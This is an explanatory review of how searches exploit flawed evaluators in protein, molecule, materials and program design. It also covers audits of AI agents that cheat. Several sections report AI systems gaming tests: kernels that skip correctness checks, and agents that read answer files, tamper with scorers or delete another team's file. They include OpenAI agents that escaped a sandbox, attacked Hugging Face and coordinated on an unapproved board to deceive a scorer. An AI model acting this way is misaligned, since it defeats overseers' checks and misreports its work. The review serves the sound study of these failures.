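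Developers can also collect new data as the chatbot changes. In 2022, Anthropic described updating its reward models about once a week with people's judgments of the latest chatbot's answers, much as Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed for learned games. The Chinese company DeepSeek largely avoided learned reward models when it trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, to reason. It had found that models learned to exploit such reward models during large-scale training, so it used automatic checks of mathematical answers and computer programs. It still needed a learned reward model to judge general helpfulness, but used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training because longer use risked the same exploitation.

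## Laboratory tests of molecules, proteins and materials designed by machine

Design-Bench uses one fitted model to score superconductors chosen by another, and the two may make the same errors. A laboratory can make the material and measure it. The gap between the predicted and measured values is the evaluator's error for that design, which makes laboratory results some of the strongest evidence on extrapolation failures. Laboratory results can also be wrong, because every measurement depends on an instrument and on how somebody interprets it. For example, chemists argued for two years over what one robotic laboratory had made.

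### Designing further from the data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and most proteins have to fold into a particular shape to work. *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues, 2023) tested how far from its training data a model can design a working protein. The test protein was GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that is only 56 amino acids long and binds to antibodies. Earlier researchers had measured the binding of nearly every version with one or two amino acids changed. The team used models fitted to those measurements to design versions with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 changes.

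The simplest model was linear, which gives each change a fixed effect and adds the effects up. A fully connected network can also learn when the combined effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors all along the chain, and a graph network applies them to amino acids that are close together in the folded protein. The team also combined 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These networks gave similar predictions for proteins with one or two changes, but their predictions diverged for proteins with more changes, and some became implausibly extreme. One combination used the median prediction. A more cautious one used the 5th percentile, so a design scored well only if about 95 of the 100 networks predicted at least that score.

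The team used eight models, including three separate convolutional networks. For each model and distance, they ran about 500 searches, sorted the results into 41 groups of similar designs and took the top scorer from each group, which gave 1,968 designs in all. Yeast cells produced the designs and displayed them on their surfaces. One fluorescent label showed whether a protein had reached the surface, and another showed whether it had bound an antibody. Cells tend to cut up proteins that don't fold, so reaching the surface suggests that a protein folded but doesn't prove it.

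| Model | 5 or 10 changes | 20 to 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or fully connected | Nearly all bind better than natural GB1 | Most neither bind nor reach the surface |
| Single convolutional or graph network | Some bind, but few of those with 10 changes beat natural GB1 | Many reach the surface, some even with 50 changes, but very few bind |
| Combined convolutional networks | About as good as the simple models | The cautious version produced a few weak binders with 20 changes |

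The models were therefore useful at up to five times the distance their data covered, but not at ten times. The simple models did best close to their data because the combined effect of a few changes is mostly the sum of their separate effects, just as lift rises almost linearly at small angles of attack.

An ordinary accuracy test would have selected the wrong model. Before making any proteins, the team tested how many of the 100 best binders each model could find among 121,174 known versions with four changes. The graph network found the most, and the linear model was the least accurate on this data set. The order was reversed when the models designed proteins with 5 or 10 changes. One likely reason is that all the known versions had their changes at the same four positions, which researchers had chosen because they interact strongly. This favours models that can represent interactions,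 whereas a new design can use positions where the effects simply add up.

The graph network's distant designs show that a protein can fold without binding the antibody. One design had 40 changes and shared less than 30% of its amino acids with natural GB1. It appeared on the yeast in more than twice the amount of natural GB1, but it did not bind. The training data recorded only binding, which a change can spoil either by damaging the part that touches the antibody or by making the protein unfold. Most of the amino acids help hold the protein together and only a few touch the antibody, so the data mainly contained information about folding. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that the convolutional and graph networks learned general rules of folding from the data and gave little weight to the binding site. A laboratory that measured only whether the proteins reached the surface would have counted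 many of these designs as successes.

In closer tests, all five of the chosen designs with 5 or 10 changes gave a stronger binding signal than natural GB1. But when the team varied the antibody concentration for several designs, their binding strength at equilibrium was not significantly different from that of natural GB1. The designs apparently released the antibody more slowly. The team suspects that the original experiment partly measured this slow release. If so, the models maximised a slightly different quantity from the one the team wanted.

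Tests of many designs from several kinds of model showed that some distant designs probably do fold and fail for another reason. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data*, an earlier study of the same protein, had tested only five designs at increasing distances. Only the nearest one dissolved, which on its own might have suggested that distant designs fail to fold.

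### Proteins optimised against a structure predictor

AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable the prediction is. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used those estimates to design proteins whose copies would join into symmetrical rings. Their program started from a random sequence and changed amino acids, favouring changes that raised the estimated reliability and made the predicted ring more regular. It usually found a high-scoring sequence within a few hundred steps.

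Wicky and colleagues put genes for 150 high-scoring designs into bacteria. Hardly any of the designs produced a useful amount of soluble protein, and none of the few that did had both the right size and the right kind of folding. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which get high confidence scores from AlphaFold2 even though real proteins with those sequences would not behave as predicted.

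They then kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a network that Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. The network learned which sequences go with which shapes from thousands of experimentally determined structures. It generated 24 to 48 sequences for each shape, and the team used AlphaFold2 only to check them. A few dozen checks give far less opportunity to find sequences that AlphaFold2 gets wrong than a search of several hundred steps, each building on the last.

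| | Sequences from the search | Redesigned sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Median yield of dissolved protein, per litre | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Produced in large amounts | Almost none | 71 |
| Size consistent with the intended ring | Not reported separately | 50 |
| Correct number of copies confirmed | None | At least 21 |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the redesigned group used only some of the shapes and had to pass a slightly stricter check, but these differences could hardly explain a 27-fold rise in yield. The team also solved the crystal structures of seven redesigned proteins, which differed from the predicted shapes by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a carbon-carbon bond. The original search had therefore produced good shapes with bad sequences, and AlphaFold2's score could not be used to separate the quality of the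 shape from the quality of the sequence.

The team could have found the problem before growing any bacteria by checking the sequences with a second structure predictor. RoseTTAFold2, which was not used in the search, made confident predictions for almost all the redesigned sequences but not for most of the original ones. A design that exploits one evaluator's errors often does badly on another, which is also why the oil prospectors' alternating scores worked.

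When crystallographers work out a protein's structure, they adjust the positions of its atoms to fit the amino acids they know are there. This may leave slight traces of each amino acid's identity in the coordinates. ProteinMPNN could have learned to rely on these traces, which newly designed shapes don't have. Dauparas and colleagues therefore moved the atoms at random by about 0.02 ångströms during training, a form of domain randomisation. The network became worse at recovering the sequences of real crystals but better at recovering those of predicted structures.

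ProteinMPNN also made some failed designs from Rosetta, an older program based on physical energy calculations, work. In one set of rings, 40% of Rosetta's sequences were soluble and none formed the right assembly. With ProteinMPNN, 88% were soluble and about 28% formed the right assembly. In a test on protein cages, 13 of ProteinMPNN's 76 sequences worked, which was similar to Rosetta's earlier success rate, but the Rosetta designs had needed more than a week of correction by hand. *Ensemble-conditioned protein sequence design with Caliby*, from October 2025, still describes ProteinMPNN as the dominant tool for this step.

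### A dispute over drug-like molecules

Chemists can't easily synthesise every molecule a model proposes, so they often use a second model to check the first. Both sides of an important dispute about generated drug molecules relied entirely on such checks, without making any molecules.

Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, argued that searches exploit flaws in the scoring model. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the experiment behind this argument and reply to it. Renz and colleagues took three sets of molecules that had been tested for activity against a particular protein. Each set had between 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active. They split each set in half and trained a random forest on the first half.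 The score to maximise was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. They also trained two control forests, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half.

The forests were about equally accurate, so many chemists would treat them as interchangeable. But as the search continued, the score from the forest guiding it rose, while the control forests' scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. This happened with three different search methods. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one forest and of one half of the data, and recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

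Langevin and colleagues tested whether the forests gave similar scores to molecules that no search had produced. They set aside a tenth of each data set, added close chemical relatives to enlarge the sample, and compared the scores. In one data set, the first forest gave its top-rated molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but the forest trained on the other half gave them less than 0.2. Selecting the highest scores from one unreliable model was enough to create a large gap, as the optimiser's curse predicts.

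They also calculated the range of control scores to expect during a search given this initial disagreement, and the observed scores did not fall below it. When they set up two tasks in which the forests agreed from the start, the gap largely disappeared.

The reply shows that Renz and colleagues' gap does not prove that the search found anything stranger than ordinary lucky errors, but it is weaker evidence that such errors were all the search found. The observed scores were averages, whereas the expected range covered 95% of individual molecules, and an average can shift a long way without leaving such a range. The new tasks also changed several things at once. In both, the search started from molecules like those in the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database. For one task, Langevin and colleagues paired similar molecules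 and put one of each pair in each half of the data. Forests trained on such similar data will share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a molecule would really work.

Under either explanation, a chemist should expect the top-scoring molecule to perform less well than predicted. The remedy is larger and cleaner data sets if Langevin and colleagues are right, and limits on the search if Renz and colleagues are right. Langevin and colleagues concede that good data would not be enough. Even when the forests agreed, one search method produced molecules that no medicinal chemist would want, such as chains of repeated nitrogen-rich rings. The forests had no way to penalise these molecules, so the problem is closer to a missing constraint than to an evaluator error.

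The 2025 review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* lists the exploitation of biases in the scoring function among the main challenges, and the 2026 review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* still calls it a risk for methods that use reinforcement learning.

### The materials of an autonomous laboratory

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, heat them and measure the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of crystals that quantum-mechanical calculations had predicted to be stable or very nearly stable.

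The robots identified their products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software then searches for the mixture of known and predicted crystals that best fits the peaks. Different crystals can produce almost the same peaks, so a good fit does not prove what the powder contains.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the A-Lab's published results. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products they counted as claimed full successes, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

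| Problem | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The proposed crystal matches the measured peaks very badly | 18 |
| The crystal used for the match is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No sign of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how different metal atoms share the positions in a crystal. In an ordered crystal each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the metals are mixed at random. The A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ was an ordered arrangement of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, which should have produced an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. The measurements showed no such peak. The spacing of the atoms instead fitted a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of material chemists have studied for many years. The repeating unit is 4.214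 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the product it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected for a mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium.

For some other products, X-rays could hardly have shown whether tin and antimony atoms had swapped places, because X-rays scatter from electrons and tin has 50 while antimony has 51. Leeman and colleagues concluded that five of the products were probably disordered compounds known since the 1980s and related to the pigment Naples yellow.

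The calculations could not have predicted disorder, because the database represents every compound as ordered. They also describe crystals at absolute zero, where random mixing does not lower the free energy as it does in a furnace. For each metal atom in a random 3:1 mixture, the free energy falls by kT × (−¾ ln ¾ − ¼ ln ¼), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.062 electronvolts, or 0.031 per atom once the oxygen is included. The A-Lab accepted targets calculated to be within 0.010 electronvolts per atom of being stable, so a term of this size can easily change which version forms in a furnace, even though the prediction may be correct at absolute zero.

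Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the group, replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. An *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues followed in January 2026. It explains that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. The team also re-analysed the measurements by hand, confirmed 36 products and classed four as inconclusive. It dropped one other compound because it had been in the training data, so the corrected result is 36 out of 57. (These are not the same 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

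The two sides still disagree about some identifications. Leeman and colleagues had to read their data off published graphs, and they don't claim that their matches are definitive. The re-analysis used the original measurements, and independent reviewers checked it. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same composition and basic structure. By that standard the A-Lab made most of its targets, which is good evidence that the software can plan a synthesis but much weaker evidence that the databases predict unknown materials.

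The straightforward failed predictions are among the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not obtain, not among these disputed products.

| Reason given by Szymanski and colleagues | Targets |
|---|---|
| The calculated stability was probably wrong | 3 |
| The reaction was too slow | 11 |
| An ingredient evaporated, or the product melted and did not crystallise | 2 |
| The target was known to be less stable than its competitors | 1 |

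Only the three failures in the top row are evaluator errors in the usual sense. In one of them, the calculations made a well-known compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen appear highly unstable, so the target seemed stable by comparison. Every attempt to make the target produced the well-known compound instead. Slow reactions don't show that a prediction was wrong. The team reground two of the slow-reacting samples by hand, heated them further and reported that both targets formed, although one was the Mg₃NiO₄ that Leeman and colleagues identified as an ordinary mixture.

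Ma and Zhao cite the episode as a reason to check the candidates that a model selects, since experts exposed the problems by examining those candidates, not by using a better measure of average accuracy.

### Success rates and what they count

The share of designed proteins that work has risen sharply. In 2022, Longxing Cao and colleagues tested at least 15,000 designs for each target protein to find some that would bind to it. BindCraft, a program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, searches for designs directly against AlphaFold2, then uses ProteinMPNN to redesign the parts of the protein away from the binding site. Between 10% and 100% of its designs bound, depending on the target. In the same year, the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of its designed antibodies bound their targets.

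These rates don't show which method is best, because some targets are much easier than others and laboratories set different thresholds for binding. A method with a good average can also fail completely on some targets. Chai Discovery tested up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of binding, ten designs would include at least one binder 83% of the time, but the company found one for only about half of its targets. The successes must have been concentrated on some targets, and an engineer working on one of the others could not expect to succeed just by making a few more designs.

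Success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Wicky and colleagues made 192 rings and report that 27 of the 30 they examined most closely had the intended number of copies. Those 27 are 14% of all the rings made, though the true share could be higher, since some of the others may have been correct. The A-Lab's corrected success rate is 63% of targets but 30% of the 353 recipes it tried.

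Most designs also pass through filters before anyone makes them. The A-Lab's team began with 432 candidates, removed those likely to react with air, which left 146, and chose 57 whose ingredients it could easily get. Wicky and colleagues made only redesigned sequences that had passed a check with AlphaFold2. Their success rates therefore apply to search and filtering together. An engineer who skipped the filters should expect a lower rate, though nobody knows how many of the rejected designs would have worked.

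Laboratories often make only a small number of designs, so the measured success rates are imprecise. Wicky and colleagues confirmed 21 of 96 rings, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 15% to 31%. Fahlberg and colleagues made 41 designs for each model at each distance, so if none in a group had worked, the real success rate could still have been as high as 7%. The linear model's designs also tended to repeat the same few changes, so 41 of them are less informative than 41 unrelated proteins.

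Unpublished failures may cause a larger bias. Suppose that 20 laboratories try a method that works 5% of the time, and each tests 20 designs. There is a 79% chance that at least one laboratory will see three or more successes, a rate of 15% or higher. If only that laboratory writes a paper, its readers will think the method is at least three times as good as it is.

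## Observations of program search scored by automatic tests

A laboratory may need weeks to make and test a protein, but a computer can run a new program through hundreds of tests in seconds. The search can also run the program itself, so it doesn't need a simulator or a fitted model. The weakness is that the tests cover only some of the situations the program will meet in use.

### The training range of a test suite

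A test suite is a set of inputs, each with a check on what the program does with it. Suppose a program has to determine whether a year is a leap year, and the suite covers every year from 1901 to 2099. A program that treats every multiple of four as a leap year passes all 199 tests, but it is wrong about 2100. A program that stores a list of the leap years in that period and returns "no" for any other year also passes. Selection favours neither program because they have the same score, although outside the tested years the first gets 3 years in every 400 wrong and the second gets 97 wrong.

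New random inputs would soon expose the stored list, but they are worse at finding rare faults. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred random tests.

Programs can also interfere with their evaluator in a way that physical designs usually can't, because a program often runs on the same computer as its tests and may be able to read or change the test files.

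GenProg evolves repairs to faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues recount that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input.

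In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. One program deleted these files, and the scoring code, with nothing to compare, then gave every program a perfect score. A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. In all three cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain actions.

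### AlphaEvolve and numerical scoring

GenProg varied its programs blindly. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a large language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new versions, which an evaluator scores. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited faults in the scoring code, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

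The clearest case was the first problem attempted, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself, for every shift from 0 to 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the overlap by numerical integration. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a very irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

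For example, a program that samples cos(2000πx) only at multiples of 0.001 gets 1 every time, so it estimates the average as 1, when the true average is 0. The function would also pass a check at those points that it is never negative, although it falls to −1 between each pair of neighboring samples. Georgiev and colleagues mention such sampled checks among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found. They report that it also exploited the mistakes of cheap language models used in the scoring, much as chatbots exploit reward models.

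They never repaired the overlap problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width. This would remove the fault because such a function is constant within each step, so nothing unexpected can happen between samples. The overlap also changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so the scoring code can find the exact minimum by checking only those shifts. The same restriction worked well on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds. The ideal function may not have steps, but the restriction loses little if there are enough of them, and one search used 50,000.

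Rounding can cause similar trouble. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it evaluates 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ as 0. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer that rounds with a slower one that uses exact fractions for a problem that depended on where a function last changes sign. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange spheres around a central one without overlaps. The scoring code could safely accept a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, because an arrangement this close can provably be turned into an exact one. AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record.

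A surprising score can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the team believed was the complete answer. The team had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. They conjectured two new inequalities from the results, and another mathematician later proved both.

### Programs for graphics processors

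A kernel here is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. AI systems run the same few kernels so many times that a faster one saves a lot of money. A benchmark usually compares the kernel's output with that of a slower reference program and then times the kernel.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors). The company reported that it had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median factor of 1.52 and in some cases by 50 or more. Outsiders could not reproduce these gains. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The exploit had let kernels (programs that run on the graphics processor)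 avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized and promised to revise its paper, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*.

Sakana had used KernelBench, a public set of tasks. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists several ways a program can pass without doing the work. Some programs include a new kernel but call an existing one instead. In others the kernel does nothing, and the evaluation code reads its output from reused memory, which can still hold the correct answer.

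A few fake results would hardly change the median of 186 speed-ups, but they could easily account for the largest ones, which attract the most attention. Comparing the reported time with the processor's memory speed can expose some fakes. For example, a kernel that adds two one-gigabyte lists of numbers has to read two gigabytes and write one, which takes at least a millisecond on a processor that can move three terabytes a second to and from memory. If the benchmark reports a twentieth of a millisecond, the kernel cannot have done the work. This check would miss a fake speed-up of 1.5 if the reference program was slow enough that a real speed-up of that size was possible.

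The problem continued after Sakana's correction. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes three families of exploits, in which kernels did work the timer did not measure, stored answers for later, or altered the test environment. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), reported speed-ups sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because a kernel computed its answer once and returned the stored copy on every later run. A kernel in real use gets new inputs, so the stored answer would be wrong. Ofria's self-copying programs had also exploited a test that always supplied the same inputs.

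Training on such scores can make the exploits more common. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write kernels by reinforcement learning. A small model often just copied or called the reference program. The paper's explanation is that a model too weak to write a correct kernel is rewarded only when it cheats, and the training method then amplifies those rare rewards. Suppose one of 16 attempts, a cheat, scores 1 and the rest score 0. If the method measures each score in standard deviations from the group's average, the cheat gets 3.9. If eight of the 16 had succeeded without cheating, each would get only 1.

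A stronger model reduced the problem but didn't end it. When asked to combine several operations into one kernel, it combined the easy ones and left the slow, important ones to existing software. The researchers then gave zero to any answer that called that software's standard functions.

### How often agents cheat

Case reports can't show how common this is, but several groups have measured how often it happens in agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. These groups use "cheating" or "reward hacking" to mean passing a check without doing the task as intended.

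The security company Gray Swan published one such measurement, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

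| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The score is an average over scenarios, so a 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in all of them, or from one that always cheats in a single scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, an engineer whose task resembled that scenario would have much more reason to worry. The scores are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance.

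Gray Swan's definition covers more than bad programs that pass tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. This did free up space, so the problem is closer to a missing constraint than to an evaluator error. The 62.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often the model's code passes its tests but doesn't work.

The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on how investigators look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In such tasks, an agent normally has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text, and the scorer checks only the string. The agents passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from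 the test system's files.

About 15% of all runs thus passed by cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a benchmark of the same type. The two audits covered different models, which may explain part of the difference. NIST also warns that its review may have missed cases, and that its figures reflect only what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

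Kouremetis then tested whether instructions reduce cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more often when given an instruction against it. The remaining cheating shifted from internet searches towards probing the test system. These results give reason to doubt that the remedy in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, adding rules against cheating to every agent's prompt, would work unless the benchmark also changes its inputs between runs.

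*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This avoids much of the uncertainty about detection and makes the measured rates of loophole use more reliable, but those rates apply to the planted loopholes, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

### Reports from ordinary use

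Reports from ordinary use cover far more situations than audits, which use tasks chosen for the purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

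*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents. Of 3,607 reports, a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The site warns that these are not verified events. Like the anecdotes about evolved designs, they can't be used to estimate how often this behaviour occurs.

Outsiders can check only what a company releases. Sakana published its kernels along with its claims, which made independent checks much easier. A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still used that archive for comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers chose the fastest kernel that was listed as correct and neither exploited the benchmark nor merely called existing software.

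Ordinary use also lacks a comparison group, so it rarely shows what caused an agent to cheat. Vaid (2026) included comparison groups in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected.

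The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Systems like AlphaEvolve show a language model the highest-scoring programs so far, so if one of those programs exploits the scoring code, the model will probably write more like it. Vaid did not test an evolutionary search, but the experiments suggest that researchers who find an exploit should remove it from the population as well as repair the scoring code.

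### Proof checkers as evaluators

Some searches use a proof checker such as Lean, which is a much stricter evaluator than a test suite. It reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. A proof can cover every possible input to a program, rather than the thousand that a test suite might try, so there are no untested inputs on which a bad design could fail.

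Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which checks them. Georgiev and colleagues note that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A correct checker rejects every invalid proof, however many an AI system tries, so the optimiser's curse does not apply.

A formal statement may still differ from what its writers meant. GenProg's sorting program, which always returns an empty list, would pass a proof checker if the theorem were "for every input, the output is in order", because an empty list is in order. The theorem must also state that the output contains the same items as the input. A formula copied from a textbook may also change meaning in Lean, where 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. But experts can read a statement closely, because it is usually far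 shorter than its proof.

A proof checker is a poor way to score a gradual search because nearly correct arguments get no credit. Thompson had the same problem when he scored his first circuits only on whether they crossed a threshold. Georgiev and colleagues therefore used numerical scores during the search and a checker at the end. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, with coordinates taken from a finite number system. It found a promising three-dimensional construction by testing many cases. Another AI system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction always works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

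The four-dimensional version required more advanced mathematics, and AlphaProof could not translate the proof, so the researchers checked it by hand. A proof would not be enough for many engineering goals. A proof checker could verify that a kernel always gives the right answer, for example, but someone would still have to time it on a real chip.

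## Studies of methods for detecting unreliable designs

Engineers can't prove that a wing will fly or that a molecule will bind, the way they can prove that a program is correct, so they want to know if a high score is unreliable before they pay to build the design. Some methods for detecting unreliable scores use only the model and its existing data. Others require true evaluations of a few designs, and their usefulness depends on which designs the engineer tests.

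### Distance from the data

Chemical regulators have formal rules about distance, because they sometimes accept a model's prediction of a property such as toxicity. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) ask the developers of each model to define its applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions have a given reliability. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.)

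In later guidance, OECD (2007) gives the example of a straight line that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. If chemists fitted the line to ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, then pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between two of theirs. Methanol and octanol are outside it because methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier. This caution is reasonable because such relationships can break down suddenly. In one series of aldehydes, molecules with more than ten carbon atoms act by a different mechanism, so the formula for the shorter ones no longer holds.

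A common measure of distance is leverage, which depends on how far an input is from the centre of the training data, relative to the data's spread. For a straight line fitted to n readings,

leverage(x) = 1/n + (x − m)²/S,

where m is the average of the n inputs and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. The usual warning limit is 3p/n, where p is the number of input variables plus one. For the eleven aerofoil readings from 0 to 10 degrees, m is 5, S is 110 and the limit is 6/11, or 0.55.

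| Angle of attack | Leverage | Predicted lift | Measured lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 12° | 0.54 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 16° | 1.19 | 1.76 | 1.45 |
| 40° | 11.2 | 4.41 | no more than about 1.15 |

A search kept within the limit would return about 12 degrees and overestimate the lift by only 5%. This is partly luck, because the formula uses the angles but not the lifts, so the limit would be the same for a wing that stalled at 11 degrees. With all twenty readings, up to 19 degrees, the limit rises to about 22 degrees, well past the stall.

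Leverage also misses gaps in the data. If an engineer had readings from 0 to 3 and from 17 to 20 degrees, leverage would be lowest at 10 degrees, although the nearest reading would be 7 degrees away. The average distance to the nearest few readings would reveal this gap.

Neither measure detects differences that the input variables leave out. OECD's 2007 guidance warns that a chemical with low leverage may still contain a toxic group that no training chemical had. For example, a halogen atom in a particular position on an ester makes it far more toxic, and a model that uses only weight and solubility could easily miss this.

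OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) does not prescribe one way to define the domain. It tells assessors to set aside predictions that are clearly outside the domain, unless there is a good reason to keep them, and warns that predictions near the boundary may be more uncertain. The warning matters more in design, because an optimiser often ends up exactly at the boundary, as it would at 12 degrees.

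Ma and Zhao tested whether distance from the training data can identify models that are unreliable for choosing candidates. They fitted 120 models to one task and counted a model as bad if, when used to choose from 1,000 candidates, it usually picked one it had overrated. They then measured how far the ten candidates each model rated highest were from the training data. Among linear models, a bad model's top ten were further away than a good model's in 97% of comparisons. Among boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the figure was 35%, when guessing would give 50%. Only seven of the 60 boosted-tree models were bad, so this result is consistent with distance giving no information. Tree models do not extrapolate upwards, so their worst errors can occur close to the data.

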